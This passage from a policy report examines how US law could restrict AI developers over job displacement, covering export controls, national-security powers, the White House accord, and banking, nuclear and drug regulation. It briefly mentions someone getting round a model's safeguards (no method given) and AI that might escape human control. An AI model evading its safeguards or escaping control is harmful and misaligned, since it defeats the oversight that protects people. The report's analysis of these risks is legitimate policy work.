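"Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% unemployment rate of April 2020, during the pandemic, or the roughly 25% rate of 1933. A government that wanted to use the tiers would have to choose one, because the difference is more than 15 million people.

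In the framework's introduction, Anthropic supports "regulations" on the pace of displacement at Tier 2 but gives no example, and the measures listed under Tier 2 are all forms of help for workers. This general support commits Anthropic to very little, because such rules could be weak or strict. Requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of AI-related job cuts would barely slow them down, while capping those cuts at 5% of staff a year might prevent a struggling company from saving itself.

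The rules seem to be for employers, but the same passage also discusses the pace of AI's "rollout" and suggests that governments may need to steer or sequence it. That could include spacing out new model releases, which would restrict developers such as Anthropic itself.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in which firms the rules cover. Its insistence that rules apply to the whole field would protect its market share. A limit on employers would bind its customers first, and public money would probably fund most of the help for workers in Tiers 1 and 2. Anthropic could also look responsible now while putting off any limits until unemployment had more than doubled. But slower displacement would mean fewer sales, and a company that cared only about sales could have left the idea out.

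One of Anthropic's proposals is for governments to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to start reporting straight away how customers use their models and how this affects workers. Reporting is a much milder requirement than a licence or a ban, but governments would need the information to judge whether stronger controls were justified.

### Brakes on employers

In a June 2026 framework, Brookings, a Washington think tank, proposed "brakes" meant to slow job automation without discouraging AI development or the wider use of AI. For example, a hospital could use AI to help its nurses but might not be allowed to replace them with it.

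Several states already restrict the use of AI in place of people. In 2025, Illinois banned its use in place of mental health professionals and community college teachers. A 2024 California law, which other states have copied, requires human judgement in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed making employers assess the effect on jobs before they automate. New York bills would tax or withhold subsidies from companies that replace workers, though Brookings classes these as "steers" because they try to influence employers' choices.

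These laws are the closest thing in the United States to controls that protect jobs from AI, and they target particular uses of it. Many exist mainly to protect patients and consumers, which gives them a stronger justification than job protection alone but limits how many jobs they can save. Brookings acknowledges that relatively few people have ever made the sensitive decisions these laws cover. Most of the laws would not help the young programmers and customer service workers whose employment has fallen.

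A bipartisan federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require disclosure of layoffs caused by AI. The bill wouldn't slow the development or use of AI, but the disclosures would help show whether restrictions are needed.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to maintain internal controls on their AI systems, check those controls themselves, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the results.

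Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court would enforce it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also said that about ten people would oversee it. On the same day, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. The government's review of new models before their release is also optional for companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

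In the opinion piece *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, Boston University researchers 王 and 吴 (2026) write that the accord concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and leaves out employment and income distribution. They suggest that governments consider a social security levy on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale. The levy would again put the cost on employers. The accord's auditors could be useful for job policy if governments also asked them to check developers' reports on how customers use AI, but the companies haven't agreed to that.

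### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who it controls | What starts the control | What ends it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developing a model above the threshold | Expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | Not law |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Anyone building or upgrading AI data centres; exporters of AI hardware | Passage of the act | For building, new laws on jobs and other subjects that expressly end the ban; for exports, comparable laws in the buyer's country | Not law |
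| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales | Passage of the act, or reaching that level of sales later | No end date for public ownership | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone developing superintelligence or other advanced AI | Passage of the act | The ban is permanent; the pause ends once a new agency has rules and reviews in place | Not law |
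| Anthropic's rules on the pace of displacement | "Firms", probably employers | About 10% unemployment and an economy that can't adapt | Not specified | A company's proposal; unemployment was 4.0% in November |
| Brookings' brakes | Mostly employers, and particular uses of AI | Varies by state; usually using AI for a protected job or decision | Varies by state | Some state laws in force, others proposed |
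| White House commitments | The six companies that signed | Signing the accord | Companies can stop at any time, because the steps are voluntary | Signed in September; not legally binding |

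## Could national-security law be used against unemployment?

No American security law clearly lets the government restrict an AI developer because its products put Americans out of work. The closest law treats unemployment as a security concern, but only when imports cause it. Since Congress hasn't passed any of the bills on AI, a president acting on job loss would have to stretch a law written for another purpose or pressure companies to cooperate. The Trump administration did both in 2026 over cybersecurity, and the pressure was harder to challenge in court.

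### Section 232 and imports

Congress passed the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* mainly to lower trade barriers, but Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The commerce secretary first investigates, consults the defence secretary, and has up to 270 days to report. If the secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and another 15 to act. The president can then "adjust the imports" of the product, usually with a tariff or a quota.

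The law requires officials to recognise a "close relation" between the nation's economic welfare and its security. When they judge whether a weaker economy could impair security, they must consider "any substantial unemployment", lost government revenue and lost skills. This is the best legal support for the argument from job loss, because Congress accepted more than sixty years ago that unemployment can be a security problem even when no weapons factories close.

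Section 232 counts unemployment only if it results from "the displacement of any domestic products by excessive imports". Claude and ChatGPT are American products, so an insurer that replaces its claims handlers with either of them isn't importing anything. Even a Chinese model might not count as an import. Section 232 covers an imported "article", and in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about a different trade law, a federal appeals court held that "articles" are physical goods, not digital files.

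Section 232 tariffs can apply to chips because they are physical goods, and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. A tariff on them would make AI more expensive and might slow job losses a little. But to justify it by unemployment, the Commerce Department would normally have to point to American chip workers who had lost their jobs to foreign chips. It would have a much weaker case if it pointed to claims handlers who had lost their jobs to American software running on foreign chips. An administration might still try, because the law lets officials weigh other factors and courts seldom question a president's judgement under Section 232. Even then, the president couldn't use the law to restrict models that developers had already built.

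### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or restrict foreign-related transactions after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026). A purely economic threat is enough, so 15% unemployment could qualify if all or a substantial part of the threat came from abroad. But if the job losses came from American developers selling AI to American employers, the threat would be domestic.

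IEEPA fits Chinese AI better. If American employers were replacing their staff with a cheap Chinese model, the president could declare an emergency and ban payments to its developer. But employers could then switch to an American model that did the same work, so the ban would protect the sales of American developers such as OpenAI more than it would protect jobs. The ban also might not stop people from downloading the Chinese model for free. IEEPA doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that AI models and their answers arguably belong in that category.

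Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade imbalances and used them to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the president's options further by ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA didn't allow this. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A president would therefore probably be unable to use IEEPA to tax automated jobs or AI tokens. Taxes are the remedy that most of the economic models support, and they would probably need Congress's approval.

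### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and can direct scarce materials to national defence. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

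The act defines national defence broadly, including energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but not employment. The government also uses it mainly to get more of what it needs, while advocates of controls want AI limited or slowed. A president could put military orders for computing power ahead of commercial ones, leaving employers with less computing power for automation. But the armed forces would need a real use for the computing power they ordered, and the government would have to pay for it.

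### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner in the United States. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department first used this power against an AI model on 12 June 2026. In a letter, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

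The administration gave the order because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and it feared the method would help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Digital Policy Alert, the department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

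The order may not have been legal. Fable's users send questions and get answers but never see the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work). Harvard Law Review points out that the department's rules don't treat "potential access" to a technology as releasing it, and that the department has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside those rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The department could answer that foreign competitors can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could affect any company that sells AI through the cloud.

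For a few weeks, one official letter did more to restrict a leading developer than any bill in Congress. But job loss couldn't have justified the letter, which cited rules on foreign military intelligence and on emerging technology that is essential to national security. If keeping foreigners from using a model protects any workers, it protects foreign ones. American employers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship could obey the same order and keep selling to every insurer in the United States.

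### Seizing the companies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close most of the American steel industry. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. Truman's case was weakened because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power five years earlier and decided against it.

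The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that AI differs from steel, which was never "a potential threat to the existence of the state". It proposes that the president put non-voting government directors on developers' boards, with access to every document about their AI. It describes this as collecting intelligence, not taking property, because the owners would keep their companies.

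Even if that argument holds for AI that might escape human control, it doesn't work for unemployment. Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a shortage of steel for weapons, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him. A president who seized Anthropic to protect office jobs would have a weaker emergency and no better legal authority.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion. Senator Sanders's bill tries to avoid this cost by calling the transfer of shares a tax. AI companies would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government took property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. It is hard to predict whether judges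 would treat the transfer of shares as a tax or as a taking. Rules that merely reduce a company's profits rarely require compensation, so restricting AI developers would cost the government much less than buying them.

A takeover would also be cheaper if the companies had already failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government turn failed developers into something like national laboratories, to keep useful technology in public hands rather than to protect jobs.

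### Free speech

Developers could also challenge a licence or a ban under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate. A model's weights look less like speech than source code does, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Text that a person writes with a model's help looks much more like speech than the weights do.

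A law to protect jobs might survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a law restricting dangerous answers, because it would target the work a model does rather than the ideas in its output. But the work of journalists, translators and illustrators is itself expression, so limiting its automation would also limit how people may produce speech.

### How far had control gone by December 2026?

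Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, based on their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention employment, and it expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the legal site Just Security, Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress.

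The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. In practice, it was hard to decline. The letter to Anthropic arrived ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration.

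The administration reportedly settled the details of the review in early August but kept them secret. In mid-October, Conner still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the review covered. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the review voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

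The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a different power, the government's control over what it buys. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

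A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by 2–1 on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California had already ruled that a parallel label, under a different rule, was an illegal punishment for the company's criticism of the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

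Even if the ruling stands, the 2018 law would be of little use against unemployment. Hegseth had to identify a risk to the Pentagon's own information systems, and layoffs at an insurance company don't pose that risk. The label also didn't stop private employers from using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. It matters more widely because other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the government.

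The government had made less progress toward owning shares in AI companies. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits. Because a company can agree to sell its shares, the government would need money, which Congress controls, but not the power to seize shares or a finding about security. The government got its stake in the chipmaker Intel largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved.

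A stake would also be a clumsy way to protect jobs. It worked at U.S. Steel because the company employed the people whose jobs were at risk. A stake in Anthropic would give the government some influence over Anthropic's own staff and products, but none over an insurer's decision to replace its claims handlers.

### How small steps could add up

The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation to happen in three stages. In the first, developers report on their models and let officials test them. In the second, officials gain a say over which models developers release and who may use them. In the third, developers do classified work, the armed forces depend on their models, and the government helps decide who gets chips and electricity. A formal takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. Until then, the companies stay private but increasingly resemble defence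 contractors.

Each step can make the next one easier. Officials who see a model before its release can ask for a delay, and a developer that depends on government contracts has a reason to agree. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this pattern. But the steps can be reversed. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules, and the Commerce Department dropped its order against Anthropic in less than three weeks. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if the government built human-level AI, but that this doesn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

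The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mass unemployment isn't among them. If this account is right, a government is unlikely to create such controls because of unemployment, but it could use them against unemployment once they existed.

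If officials had a month with every new model before its release, they could ask a developer to wait until after an election to release one that was unusually good at accountancy. No law would authorise the request, but the developer might agree anyway. Courts would be unlikely to help, because they can enforce legal limits only if somebody sues in time. In June, Anthropic's customer sued 11 days after the order, and a week later the order was no longer in force. An informal request would leave a judge even less to review.

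### Is mass unemployment a threat to national security?

Supporters of a broad definition of national security argue that mass unemployment can weaken a country as much as an attack can. It reduces the tax revenue that pays for defence, wastes skills the country may need in a war, and can cause unrest that a hostile government could exploit. By this reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether the damage comes from a foreign army or an American software company. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 is a good precedent for them, because Congress made a similar connection between unemployment and security in it.

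Critics object to the national-security label because security law often lets officials act quickly, in secret and on evidence that nobody outside the government can check, and judges are reluctant to overrule them. With the June order, for example, Commerce sent its letter without warning, the public saw the text only when Bloomberg published it four days later, and the two sides never agreed on how serious the flaw was. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis for the order was at least plausible, but wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process before the government switches models on and off.

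The critics have the better argument. An attack can justify speed and secrecy because it may come without warning and publishing the evidence could help the enemy. Neither reason applies to unemployment. The government publishes unemployment figures every month, and a public hearing on the causes would not help an enemy. Economists also disagree about how many jobs AI has displaced, so an official acting in secret would be more likely to get the facts wrong.

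Using national-security law against unemployment would also have no obvious limit. Section 232 covers only imports. Without a similar restriction, a president could treat any company that put a competitor out of business as a threat to national security. Supporters are right that mass unemployment could do as much damage as some attacks, but that is a reason for Congress to act and doesn't show that the president should be able to act without it.

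The best argument for using national-security law is that Congress might be too slow or too divided to act if unemployment rose by several points in a few months. Congress could prepare for that by passing a law in advance, without calling unemployment a security threat. The law could give the president specific powers once unemployment reached a stated level, require published evidence and court review, and end the powers automatically after a year or two.

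### Which controls would need a new law?

Almost all the proposed controls would need new legislation if job loss were the reason for them. Congress passed a licensing law for nuclear power, and it would have to pass one for AI too.

| Control | What the government can do now | What it would need to act on job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers on how customers use their models | Demand information for national defence | A new law |
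| Approval before a model's release | Ask for access, apply pressure, or try to use export controls | A new law |
| A tax on AI use or automated jobs | Nothing without Congress | A new law |
| Limits on imported chips | Impose tariffs or quotas after a Section 232 investigation | A finding that imports caused the unemployment |
| Public shareholdings | Buy shares if the company agrees | Money from Congress |
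| Seizure of a developer | Nothing without Congress | A new law and probably fair compensation |
| Limits on replacing staff with AI | Set some conditions for federal contractors | A new federal or state law for other employers |

The most useful power a president already has may be setting conditions for federal contractors. It applies to employers and has nothing to do with national security. Companies with federal contracts employ roughly a fifth of American workers. Presidents have used a 1949 law on government purchasing to set minimum wages at those companies, and a president could try to use it to make them give notice before they replace staff with AI. Courts disagree about how far this power extends, and several blocked Biden when he used it to require Covid vaccinations.

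## What do banking, nuclear power and drug regulation show?

Governments strictly control banks, nuclear plants and drug makers without waiting for a company to do something wrong. That supports premise 4, that states may restrict private firms to protect everyone else. It gives much weaker support for restricting AI developers over job loss, because most rules in these industries exist to prevent failures such as a bank collapse or a reactor leak, whereas AI displaces workers when it does what the buyer wanted.

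### Banks

A failing bank harms people who never dealt with it. Its lenders lose money, nervous customers pull their savings out of similar banks, and selling its assets in a hurry lowers the value of similar assets held by others. In 2008, companies such as Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG did the same kind of damage, though they weren't ordinary banks and hadn't faced the same rules.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which automatically puts the largest banks under stricter Federal Reserve rules. For other financial companies, it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the treasury secretary. The council can designate a company as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI) by a two-thirds vote that must include the secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*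 (2025). The Fed then supervises the company and is supposed to set rules on how much capital and cash it holds, how much it lends to any one borrower, and how it would close down in an orderly way if it failed. Capital is money from shareholders, which can absorb losses because the company doesn't have to repay it.

Every year the Fed also runs a stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and the Fed projects that it would fall to 9% in that recession. The Fed then sets the bank's buffer at 3.5%, which is the three-point fall plus half a point for a year of planned dividends. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%, for a total of 8%. If its capital drops below 8%, the Fed limits its dividends and bonuses.

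These rules have made banks sturdier. Large American banks have more than twice as much capital, relative to their risks, as they had in early 2009. They kept lending through the pandemic, though partly because the government gave so much support to households and businesses. The tests can still miss a serious danger. Rising interest rates sank Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, while the Fed's scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that rates would be very low or falling. The bank hadn't taken the test in any case, because Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules for banks of its size.

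The cost to borrowers seems modest. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated in 2010 that each extra percentage point of capital raises loan rates by about 0.13 points, or about $390 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Less visibly, some lending moves to companies outside the rules, such as private credit funds, where regulators know less about the risks.

### How MetLife got out

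The council has designated only four companies that aren't banks: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still a SIFI.

In July 2013 the council told MetLife, a large insurer, that it was considering the company for designation. Their representatives met 12 times and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages before the council voted 9–1 for designation in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) cancelled the designation on two grounds.

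The first ground was that the council had dropped its own standards without saying so. Its guidance promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and went on to the consequences, without estimating how large they would be. The second ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) notes MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in compliance costs could make it more likely to fail, which the council had never addressed.

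The day after the ruling, GE Capital asked the council to lift its designation. It had a good case, having sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. By then Prudential was larger than when the council designated it, and the council blacked out much of its published explanation. The first Trump administration dropped the government's appeal against MetLife.

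GE Capital's shrinkage suggests that the threat of stricter rules can change a company's behaviour. Nobody can say whether the rules would have helped, because the Fed never finished them for companies that weren't banks. The Congressional Research Service says the Fed struggled to adapt bank rules to other kinds of business and couldn't clearly explain their benefits. It also thinks that four companies were too few, because they could complain that the council had singled them out while their competitors carried on as before.

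The Financial Stability Oversight Council can still designate companies, but it has stopped doing so. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. In March 2026 the council proposed making designation harder again. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the council would first try to address risky activities across a whole market. It would designate a company only if that failed, the company was likely enough to get into trouble and the benefits justified the costs. The company would usually get 180 days to fix the problem first. In July the council was still working on the final version.

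An agency that designated AI developers because of job loss would face a harder version of MetLife's lawsuit. It would have to estimate how many jobs a developer's models were likely to eliminate and weigh that against cheaper services and higher output. Economists disagree about both. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a simple threshold into law, as it did for the largest banks and as several of the AI bills would do. But a company can exceed a threshold for sales or computing power without threatening anyone's job.

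### Failure and success

Existing law wouldn't cover AI developers, because a company qualifies for designation only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets are related to financial activities. Congress could change that, but the rules would still address threats to financial stability rather than job loss.

Regulators make banks hold more capital because a bank is most dangerous when it fails, but an AI developer displaces workers when its products succeed. If Anthropic had to hold an extra $20 billion of capital, it would be more likely to survive a bad year and keep selling models that replace claims handlers. A plan for its orderly failure would protect customers and lenders if AI disappointed investors, but it would not help the workers its models had replaced.

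Dodd-Frank's second ground for designation comes closest to covering harm from a company's success. It lets the council designate a company because of the nature, size or mix of its activities, even if the company isn't in distress. The council didn't rely on this ground for MetLife. The danger must still be to financial stability, so the council would have to show that job losses were threatening lenders or markets, as they might if enough people stopped paying their mortgages.

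The council has at least started to discuss the question. Its July meeting covered AI's implications for the labour market, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). In September, Treasury staff told the council that household finances were broadly healthy, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

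### A stress test for job loss

The Federal Reserve already tests banks against very high unemployment. Its 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed that unemployment would peak at 10%, with house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the 2025 test, which assumed the same unemployment peak, all 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite projected losses of about $550 billion. This is good evidence that the largest banks could survive the lower end of Dario Amodei's unemployment forecast, at least if the downturn resembled an ordinary recession.

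Job losses caused by AI might not look like an ordinary recession. The Fed's stress-test scenario for banks covers about two years, and in past recessions the lowest-paid workers usually suffered most. An AI scenario should assume that unemployment stays at 10% for much longer and hits well-paid office workers in a few expensive cities, and that software companies default while chip makers prosper. The test should also include life insurers and private credit funds, which the Fed's test leaves out.

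Testing the safety net would be just as useful. In an imaginary state with a labour force of 3 million, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would add 180,000 unemployed people. If each received $450 a week for 26 weeks, the state would pay out $2.1 billion. If it had $1.5 billion in its unemployment fund, it would have to find another $600 million. If the job losses lasted and Congress told states to pay for 52 weeks, the bill would double to $4.2 billion. The test would also show who gets nothing. In a hiring freeze, many of the 180,000 would be graduates who had never held a job and so didn't qualify for benefits.

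A state that failed such a test could build up its fund or arrange a federal loan in advance. Stress tests work for banks mainly because a bank that fails one also has a specific step to take. It is much less clear what an AI developer should do after failing a test. No amount of capital would save the jobs, and a forecast of which jobs a new model will eliminate would rest on the same exposure scores that have poorly predicted what employers do.

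Only some of the Fed's latest stress-test reforms would suit a job-loss test. In September 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment would be valuable because many of the assumptions about AI are in dispute. But averaging would be a mistake when AI models improve so quickly, since half the result would describe last year's technology.

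### Nuclear power

Advocates of national-security-style controls often have nuclear power in mind, because the United States has controlled it more tightly than almost any other civilian industry. A nuclear accident can spread radiation over a wide area, and the materials and knowledge used in power plants can help someone build a bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of the materials that could fuel a bomb and of almost all the facilities that made them. It also made information about making weapons or nuclear fuel secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel. Nuclear power therefore moved from a state monopoly to regulated private companies, which is the opposite direction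 from soft nationalisation.

A company that wants to build a reactor today sends its design and site details to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's staff check whether the plant could withstand equipment failures, earthquakes and other hazards, and assess its environmental effects. Outside experts review the safety case, and opponents can ask for a hearing. The company traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. Inspectors then check that the plant matches the approved design, and some work there for as long as it runs. Companies must also account for their nuclear material and get permission to export it.

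American commercial nuclear plants have an excellent safety record. No accident at one is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The controls on nuclear weapons are harder to judge. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. But treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making the material probably did more to limit the spread than American secrecy did. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine from explaining how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

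### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

Nuclear plants became much more expensive to build, partly because of regulation. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that between 1971 and 1978 the cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% after inflation, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He mostly blamed new safety requirements. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost. Rule changes during construction were especially expensive because builders had to tear out finished work and borrow money for longer.

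Later research found a wider range of causes. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) analyzed the costs of American plants over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Later plants of the same design also tended to cost more than the first one, even though builders should have been learning from experience.

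Other countries' records also suggest that strict safety rules don't have to make costs rise sharply. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs fell in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors, though the Korean figures came from the industry. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. Poor management and a shortage of experienced workers contributed a lot to the delay and extra cost.

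Licensing clearly helped to slow American nuclear power, though it did not kill it. Only one new reactor started operating in the United States from 1997 to 2022, but cheap gas and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged building. Delay also harms people. When Germany closed nuclear plants, mostly coal replaced them, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

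Nuclear licensing slowed the industry by making every plant more expensive, including the safest ones. Supporters of controls could argue that if licensing slowed nuclear power for decades, it could also slow AI, but the nuclear slowdown was much like the slower progress in which Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit.

Nuclear material is also a poor physical comparison for AI models. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can track it, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Nuclear safety review does not consider competition, and any help owed to displaced workers is not the inspectors' responsibility. A reactor whose cheap power closed every coal mine in the state would pass as easily as one that closed none.

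The history of nuclear regulation does show one risk of public ownership. Until 1974 the same commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion first, and Congress split it in two. The commissioners of Senator Sanders's proposed fund would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous liquid and sold it as a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety, and officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

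Congress passed a law the next year that made companies show a drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world, Congress also required proof that drugs work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept thalidomide off the American market because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, wasn't satisfied with the safety evidence.

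A drug now goes through several steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people.
2. A few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take it in a first trial that looks for side effects and a safe dose.
3. Up to several hundred patients take it in a second trial, which gives early evidence of whether it works.
4. Hundreds or thousands of patients take part in larger trials. Usually chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment.
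5. The FDA reviews the results, normally within about a year, and approves the drug for particular uses if the benefits outweigh the risks.
6. The company and doctors report side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval.

About one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches the market. Estimates of the average cost of developing an approved drug range from about $1.3 billion (Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten) to $2.6 billion (Joseph DiMasi and colleagues). Both include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. Companies would do some of the testing even if no law required it, so these figures overstate the cost of regulation.

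### Delayed medicines and harms avoided

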